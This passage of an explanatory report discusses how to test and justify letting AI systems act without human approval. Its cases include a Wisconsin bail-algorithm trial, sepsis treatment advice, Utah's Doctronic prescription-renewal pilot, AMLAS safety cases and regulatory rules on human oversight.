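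Prospective evidence from diabetes is also preliminary. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, 16 patients received insulin doses chosen with a learned policy. Their average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, with no severe episodes of low blood sugar. The trial had no control group, so closer attention or other care could explain some or all of the fall.

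### A trial in a Wisconsin court

A randomised trial can measure how a decision system affects outcomes, even where the law requires a person to decide. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses one such trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first court appearance there, a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash bail or can sign a promise to return, called a signature bond. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

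The researchers randomised only whether the judge saw the assessment. The judge made every decision, so no defendant's bail depended on an algorithm alone. The analysis uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

They count two kinds of error. A *false negative* is a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime. A *false positive* is cash bail for someone who would not have committed one under a signature bond. Nobody can observe a false positive directly, because it depends on what a person given cash bail would have done under a signature bond.

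Randomisation makes it possible to measure the change in false positives without counting them. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 cases to each group (invented numbers):

| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 150 | 140 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 600 | 590 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 270 |

Random assignment gave each group about the same number of people who would commit no crime under a signature bond. With the score, ten fewer of these people received a signature bond, so ten more must have received cash bail. The score therefore prevented ten false negatives but added ten false positives, and the total number of errors did not change.

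The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, but its recommendation is known for every case. Suppose that, among the judge-alone cases, it recommended cash bail for 200 people who received signature bonds, and 60 of them committed new crimes. Following the algorithm would have corrected 60 errors and added 140, a net increase of 80. Suppose it also recommended signature bonds for 50 people who received cash bail. Following it would have corrected 50 errors if none of them would have committed a crime, and added 50 if all of them would have. The algorithm alone would therefore have made between 30 and 130 more errors than the judge. This is *partial identification*, in which the data give a range rather than a single value, as they did for the compressor. Here, every value in the range favors the judge. The range is narrow when the judge and the algorithm seldom disagree.

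In the real trial, the judge went against the recommendation in just over 30% of cases. Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but had no statistically significant effect on the rate of either kind of error. The algorithm alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, and its total error rate for non-white arrestees was clearly higher than the judge's. Across all arrestees, the judge was clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a signature bond followed by a crime. The algorithm was not clearly better at any relative weight between 0.01 and 100.

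The same method can assess an algorithm that was not part of the trial, if researchers can run it on the trial's cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried Llama 3, a language model that newer ones have since far surpassed, and found that it was also harsher than the judge. They then looked for cases in which showing the assessment would help, and found it worth showing only for people with many risk factors. Even this selective use lowered the error rate by only about 1 percentage point.

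These errors concern baseline risk rather than the benefit of acting, so cash bail counts as correct if the person would have committed a crime under a signature bond, even if bail would not have prevented the crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Measuring the benefit would require stronger assumptions.

### When one case affects the next

The trial's calculations also assume that seeing the assessment in one case does not change the judge's decision in another. Raji and Liu (2025) question this assumption in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. The trial's only judge saw the assessment just in even-numbered cases. A judge who gets advice in only half of cases may ignore it to treat everyone consistently, but might rely on it if it were always available.

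They describe three ways in which a trial's design could change a judge's *responsiveness*, the probability of following advice that conflicts with the judge's own view:

- Exposure: responsiveness rises with the share of cases in which the judge sees advice.
- Capacity: it falls as the judge sees more high-risk warnings.
- Trust: it falls as the judge sees the algorithm make more mistakes.

Suppose a judge who always followed the advice would impose cash bail 10 percentage points more often. Responsiveness rises linearly with exposure, from 20% when advice is rare to 80% when the judge sees it in every case. In a trial that shows advice in half of the cases, responsiveness is 50%, so the measured effect is 5 points. If the court then provides advice in every case, the effect will be 8 points, so the trial's estimate, though accurate for half adoption, would be too low for full adoption.

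Limited capacity can bias an experiment in the opposite direction. A judge who has time to consider ten warnings a day may respond to most of them while the experiment covers half the cases, but to far fewer once the system covers every case and the number of warnings doubles. The same could happen to the compressor's operator if a plant tested an alarm on half of its machines and then installed it on all of them.

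A trial can avoid the mixture by randomising decision-makers, so that some judges always see advice and others never do. Raji and Liu simulated this design using the Dane County data and invented judges. It changed the measured effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but made little difference for white men. These figures depend on how the invented judges were assumed to behave, and are not evidence that the real judge behaved this way.

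The original researchers had tested for such spillover and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that the test shuffled which cases had advice but kept the overall share the same, so it could not detect an effect of that share on responsiveness.

Randomising people instead of cases requires many decision-makers. With only two judges, one harsher than the other, nobody could separate the effect of the advice from the difference between the judges. Clinical Trials Arena describes a trial with 66 physicians and 301 patients that randomised the physicians to test whether rapid feedback from a language model improved compliance with a sepsis protocol.

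### Why a result for advice does not carry over to autonomy

Each kind of test validates a different part of the arrangement:

| Test | What it can validate |
|---|---|
| Scoring predictions on old records | The model, while people keep acting as they did |
| Reweighting old records | The policy, if enough cases match and the records include the reasons for past actions |
| Shadow mode | That the model runs on live data, and how often staff disagree with it |
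| Randomising who sees the advice | The operator and model together, and the model alone within bounds |
| Letting the model act in randomly chosen cases | The policy acting alone, under the conditions tested |

Scoring predictions again after deployment is no substitute for the later tests, because a harmful model can make its own predictions come true.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) reweighted the records of 6,928 sepsis patients to compare a model's policy with the doctors' treatment. On average, the policy's estimated value was 2.97 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61), but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. For example, where the reasonable treatments varied widely, the policy's estimated value was 1.43 points lower than the doctors', though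 that difference could be due to chance.

They then gave 228 American critical-care physicians complex written cases of this kind and hid the advice in one case per physician. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

| | Decisions rated optimal |
|---|---|
| Physicians without advice | 47.1% |
| Physicians shown one recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| The recommendation, if always followed | 31.8% |

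The improvement over physicians without advice was not statistically significant, but the difference between the last two rows is much larger. Physicians often improved a poor recommendation by changing it slightly, for example by adjusting the dose, and some wrote that the advice had made them reconsider the patient. If a hospital had looked only at the 56.3% and let the model choose treatments for such patients, it would have removed the physicians who were correcting the model. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the ratings are expert opinion rather than survival, so 31.8% is not the model's success rate in ordinary practice.

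A disappointing trial of advice can also underestimate what the model could do alone, if operators spoil more good recommendations than they correct bad ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues' bounds help with single decisions such as bail, but a controller's actions also affect which situations arise next. If an operator rejects the controller's first bad setting, the trial never reaches the situation in which the controller would have chosen a second one.

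ENEOS's controller advised operators for six months, but this did not show what would have happened under the settings they rejected. The controller could choose those settings once it moved the valves itself. The 35-day run provided evidence about the controller acting alone, but it was too short to provide more than a little evidence about rare failures.

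## Showing that a system is safe enough to act alone

ENEOS's controller ran its column for 35 days without a manual takeover. If we count each day as a separate trial, we can say with 95% confidence that takeovers would be needed on at most about one day in 12. To show with the same confidence that a certain kind of accident happens no more than once a century, the controller would have to run for about 300 years without one.

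### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time it acts, independently of the other times. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

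*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this figure a 95% upper bound. Even a few failures raise it considerably:

| Failures seen | Upper bound | After 250 trials | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 1.2% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 1.9% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 2.5% | 63,000 |

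The rule assumes that someone notices every failure. If reviewers notice only half of them, 250 apparently clean trials rule out rates above 2.4%, twice the figure in the table. It also assumes that later cases resemble the earlier ones, so trials held in summer provide little evidence about a fault that appears only in freezing weather.

### The gate in Utah's prescription pilot

Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew prescriptions through a chatbot made by Doctronic. State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah has a programme that lets it waive rules temporarily so that companies can test AI products.

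According to ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* (2026), physicians must approve the first 250 renewal decisions in each medication category before the system can work independently. The contract has a weaker gate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed the previous October despite its title, counts 250 patients across all drugs:

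| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), first published in JAMA Health Forum, also gives the figure as 250 patients. The contract lists 192 drugs in nine classes, so a separate gate for each class would have required 2,250 reviews.

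Phase one is decision support, because a physician must approve every prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. Phase two is already close to full autonomy, because a physician may not find an error until after the patient has taken the drug.

If all 250 patients in phase one had safe renewals, the true rate of unsafe ones could still be as high as 1.2%. If the next 1,000 were also safe, that upper limit would fall to 0.24%, or about one in 420. Both limits are for the average over all 192 drugs, and 250 patients is little more than one per drug. The drugs include apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. If 2% of the patients took one of these, phase one would include about five of them, and five safe renewals would rule out only unsafe rates above 45%.

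Phase three would be slow to reveal a rare error. Suppose the system handled 10,000 renewals a month, one of them dangerous. There would be 12 dangerous renewals a year, and a 5% to 10% sample would include about one at most.

### Safeguards and results

Doctronic's system has other protections. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle, and the software checks a national prescription database for a more recent dose. The chatbot then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not prescribe a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. It must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The state waived its own enforcement, but injured patients can still sue.

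Before the pilot, the company compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations. Their treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. This study is only indirect evidence for prescription renewals, because advising someone with a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether to continue a drug for a chronic condition.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The second physician saw only renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate.

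The AI passed the other 28% of requests to a physician. Physicians agreed with 69% of these referrals and thought the rest were too cautious.

The contract lists agreement with physicians among its benchmarks but sets no pass mark. Utah's second renewal pilot, which a company called Legion runs for psychiatric drugs, does. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall short, although the two pilots may count agreement differently. Even Legion's test allows four disagreements in the first 250 requests, a result compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%.

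A physician can disagree with the AI without the patient being in danger. The State of Utah's slides *Healthcare AI* report that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another. If so, even a physician might not meet a 98% pass mark. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, reports that the disputed cases ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk" and that no serious safety incidents had been reported. But physicians were approving every renewal at that stage, so this record reflects the AI and physicians working together.

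Agreement can also hide errors, because the physicians judged each renewal using the information that the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient with failing kidneys takes metformin, a diabetes drug that becomes riskier as kidney function declines, and does not mention a recent blood test. The AI renews the drug, and the physician reads the same interview and agrees. The pilot would record this as a success. To detect such errors, someone would have to compare the decisions with patients' full medical records or follow the patients afterwards.

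The state has considered part of this problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. The slides later listed improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot. They also mention an independent evaluation and the removal of one drug from the list.

### Objections, and where the pilot stands

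The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. Soon afterward, in April, 11 of the board's 14 members urged the state to suspend it, arguing that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment and that patients who go without one can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argues that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every decision. This answers the objection to phase one, but the board was also worried about what would come after it.

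In June the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence of safety. It argued that agreement rates alone cannot establish safety, and asked for studies of whether the AI misses clinically important problems, wrongly denies refills or does worse for some groups of patients. Wrong denials can also cause serious harm by interrupting treatment.

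*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. However, Fierce Healthcare reported seven months into the pilot that the pilot was still in phase one. By then, the state and the licensing board had set up a joint working group.

Utah has extended the programme to harder decisions. In October it approved three more pilots, covering acne prescriptions, refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot is the first in which an AI will write initial prescriptions, and it has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The new pilots could eventually provide care without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management,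 women's health*, 2026). Evidence from renewals supports the new pilots only weakly, because a patient who renews a drug has already taken it, usually without serious trouble.

### Testing where failures should occur

If engineers can work out what would cause a rare failure, they don't have to wait for it to turn up by chance. Suppose the compressor's sensor reads low in freezing weather, so the controller may leave a worn bearing at full load. A *causal hazard model* is a diagram of such a chain, which here runs from the cold to the low reading, then to the controller's decision, and then to the broken bearing.

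If 2% of episodes happen in freezing weather and, independently, 25% involve a worn bearing, both occur in 0.5% of episodes. The failure rate from this combination is 0.5% multiplied by the failure rate when both are present. To keep it below one in 10,000, the controller must fail in fewer than 2% of freezing episodes with a worn bearing. By the 3/*n* rule, 150 tests under those conditions without a failure are enough to show this, compared with 30,000 on episodes picked at random.

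This reduction in testing is only as reliable as the diagram. If cold also wears out bearings, so that half of them are worn on freezing nights, the dangerous combination makes up 1% of episodes and the engineers need 300 clean tests. Gansch and colleagues criticised ordinary fault trees for leaving out links of this kind. If loose sensors can also cause the accident but are missing from the diagram, none of the 300 tests will reveal that. Random trials are still worth running, because a failure the diagram can't explain would show that the diagram is incomplete.

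In Utah, a hazard diagram would show that the AI and the reviewing physician both depend on what the patient says. Testers could pose as patients with failing kidneys and not mention their blood test. An outside team has already tried to misuse Doctronic's system and found potential vulnerabilities, though the state concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely.

Operators won't want to run 150 tests on real compressors in the cold, so most of the tests would take place in a simulator. Thirty thousand clean runs show that the controller is safe in the simulated plant. To extend that conclusion to the real plant, engineers have to validate the simulator separately, in the conditions that matter most. They could recreate the conditions before the 48 recorded failures at high vibration. If the simulated machine never fails in some of those conditions, the simulator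 lacks whatever broke the real machines. They should also check how the simulator responds to load cuts, since it can reproduce ordinary vibration accurately and still get their effect wrong.

The controller can also run in shadow mode beside the operators, which is an inexpensive way to collect thousands of real readings, including odd ones that no simulator would produce. For prescriptions, shadow mode also improves on Utah's first phase because physicians decide before seeing the AI's answer. The answer can't influence them, so their agreement with it is stronger evidence that it is right. As in hospitals, though, shadow mode cannot show what would have happened if the system had acted.

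### Staged release and updates

A staged release limits how much damage an undiscovered fault can do. The plant might let the controller run one compressor with a spare beside it, then five, then all of them, and move to the next stage only after meeting a target set in advance. The plant also needs a rule for returning to an earlier stage. In *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks applicants for benchmarks for moving between phases and a procedure for returning to an earlier phase if results get worse. Under its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office also expects companies to publish their current phase and the dates of any changes.

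Because applicants propose the benchmarks, a company could choose ones it expects to pass. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) objects to this approach, in which companies set their own standards, persuade regulators to accept them and study performance after release. Bressman would prefer national licensing for clinical AI, with tests of competence before practice and supervision afterwards. Utah's slides list a similar idea, including a monitored "digital residency", among the long-term options.

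An update can make earlier evidence obsolete. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals, because physicians found many of its referrals too cautious. The tuned system would approve some requests that the tested version sent to a physician, and the tested version's record of clean approvals provides no evidence about those requests. The company also hopes to add injectable drugs.

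After each update, engineers can avoid the waste of starting again from zero by running the new version on recorded cases and asking physicians to examine only the decisions that changed. If 12 out of 1,250 decisions changed, physicians could review them in an afternoon. Recorded cases are not enough when the update changes the chatbot's questions, because they do not contain patients' answers to the new ones. Similarly, the compressor's recordings do not contain the readings that would have followed a different load setting.

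### A safety case, step by step

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The nuclear, rail and aviation industries have used safety cases for years. A safety case usually breaks one broad claim into narrower ones until each is supported by a test result or a document, and it states the assumptions made.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a method for building a safety argument about a learned component. Its example is software that finds stop signs in a car's camera images.

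1. Scope. The engineers start from what could go wrong with the whole car and work out what the component must do. It must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. It must report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and it must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
2. Requirements for the model. They translate these needs into quantities that a machine-learning team can test. Here the model must score at least 0.90 on *mean average precision*, which combines finding the signs, avoiding false ones and locating them correctly. It must keep that score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.
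3. Data. They show that the training and test data are relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled, balanced and complete.
4. Training. They justify how they built and chose the model.
5. Verification. They test it on images it did not learn from.
6. Deployment. They check that it still meets the car's safety requirements once it is installed.

When engineers find a problem at one stage, they go back to an earlier one. If the model fails in heavy fog at stage 5, they may have to revise the requirements and collect more images taken in fog.

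An error in translating the first stage into the second can go unnoticed. Suppose the model detects 19 of 20 signs in every frame but always misses the twentieth, which has faded. It meets the 95% target on average, but the car will drive past the faded sign every time, so the requirement has to hold for each sign separately. The 1% limit on false signs still allows up to 18 false detections a minute at 30 frames a second, so the car must wait for several detections in a row before it brakes. Paterson and colleagues require the engineers to justify the 0.90 by showing that a model that reaches it also meets the three original requirements.

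The list of conditions has six features with three or four settings each, which makes 1,728 combinations. A causal hazard model can show which of these to test most thoroughly. Low sun and a dirty windscreen, for example, may be blinding only when they occur together. The model can also support AMLAS's assumption that someone has correctly identified the hazards of the whole system.

AMLAS might have caught the mistake in the compressor's 4.8%. At stage 3, the engineers would have to show that the data represent the conditions in which the controller will work. The records come from a plant where operators cut the load on 90% of shaking machines, and the controller will replace those operators. But an engineer who judged relevance only by temperature and machine type could still approve the data.

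Paterson and colleagues' method is mainly for components trained in advance on labelled examples, rather than generative AI such as language models. It therefore does not transfer directly to Doctronic's chatbot, where patients can type anything.

### When an operator counts as a safety layer

A safety case for decision support usually relies on the person who approves the output. If the machine makes a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 1,000 and the physician catches nine out of ten of these mistakes, only one renewal in 10,000 goes through with a dangerous mistake. Engineers make the same calculation for two independent safety valves.

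We can't assume that the physician catches nine out of ten dangerous mistakes, because automation bias can lower that rate and she may make the same mistakes as the machine. If she catches only one in five, a dangerous mistake gets through in one of every 1,250 cases, and her approval adds very little safety.

In Utah, physicians questioned 9% of the AI's renewals, so they were evidently not approving everything automatically. A second physician sided with the AI in about two thirds of those cases. Neither figure measures how many bad renewals both the AI and the first physician approved.

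The organisation can test this by adding made-up cases with known mistakes to the operator's ordinary work, without telling her which they are, and stopping them before they affect anyone. The 3/*n* rule also applies to her. If she catches all of 30 planted errors, her true miss rate is probably below 10%, which would justify the figure of nine out of ten errors caught. If she misses one of the 30, the upper bound rises to about 15%.

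The planted errors have to resemble the machine's real ones and be nearly as rare, because people search harder when they expect to find something. The reviewer should have her normal workload and screen. She will catch almost none of the errors caused by a blood test that neither she nor the machine can see, so the safety case should not count her approval as protection against them.

In supervised autonomy, the human supervisor also has to act in time. If the compressor needs its load cut within two minutes, catching a fault after three minutes counts as a miss. The plant should repeat the test after several months of smooth running, when her attention and skill may have declined. A trial of advice shows whether outcomes improve on average, but it may contain too few dangerous errors to measure how many people catch, which is what these tests measure.

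### What regulators require

Current rules differ in how much they rely on human oversight. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. These requirements permit decision support and supervised autonomy, but are hard to reconcile with a system that nobody could interrupt. The Act generally does not require a person to approve each decision, although two people must confirm any identification made by remote biometrics. Providers must document their risk management and testing, and they assess their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The original text applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed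 postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as courts and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI in aviation into three levels. At level 1 the AI assists a person. At level 2 it works with a person as a team and may carry out some decisions under supervision, and at level 3 it acts with much greater independence. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only the first two levels. In it, EASA asks developers for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the data, training and testing of the model. This overlaps with AMLAS. EASA also asks them to assess safety and to show that the crew can understand what the AI is doing.

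In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, health professionals can review the basis of its recommendations themselves, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. This condition requires that professionals be able to review the basis, which is easier to establish than whether they actually do. Software that counts as a device generally needs evidence of safety and effectiveness, or of equivalence to a device already on the market, before it can be sold.

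When a system prescribes on its own, no professional reviews its reasons. Bressman argues that Doctronic's system is a device under the guidance of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. A bill in Congress would allow AI systems to prescribe with state approval, which Bressman takes as a sign that current law is unclear at best. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) also examines the FDA's role. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. In practice, then, the state's contract determines what proof the Utah system needs.

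DNV publishes a recommended practice on AI assurance for industrial plants, DNV-RP-0671. Such documents are voluntary unless a contract or regulator adopts them. DNV's announcement of a related position paper describes the approach (DNV, 2026), which starts with a model of the whole system, including the people who work with the AI, and links each safety claim to evidence and assumptions. This could suit any of the three arrangements if the evidence matches the one in use. DNV also wants companies to keep renewing the evidence as models, data and operating conditions change. For instance, if the compressor's controller retrained itself on records from a period when it had cut every load, the plant would have to reopen the safety case before the new version could operate a valve.
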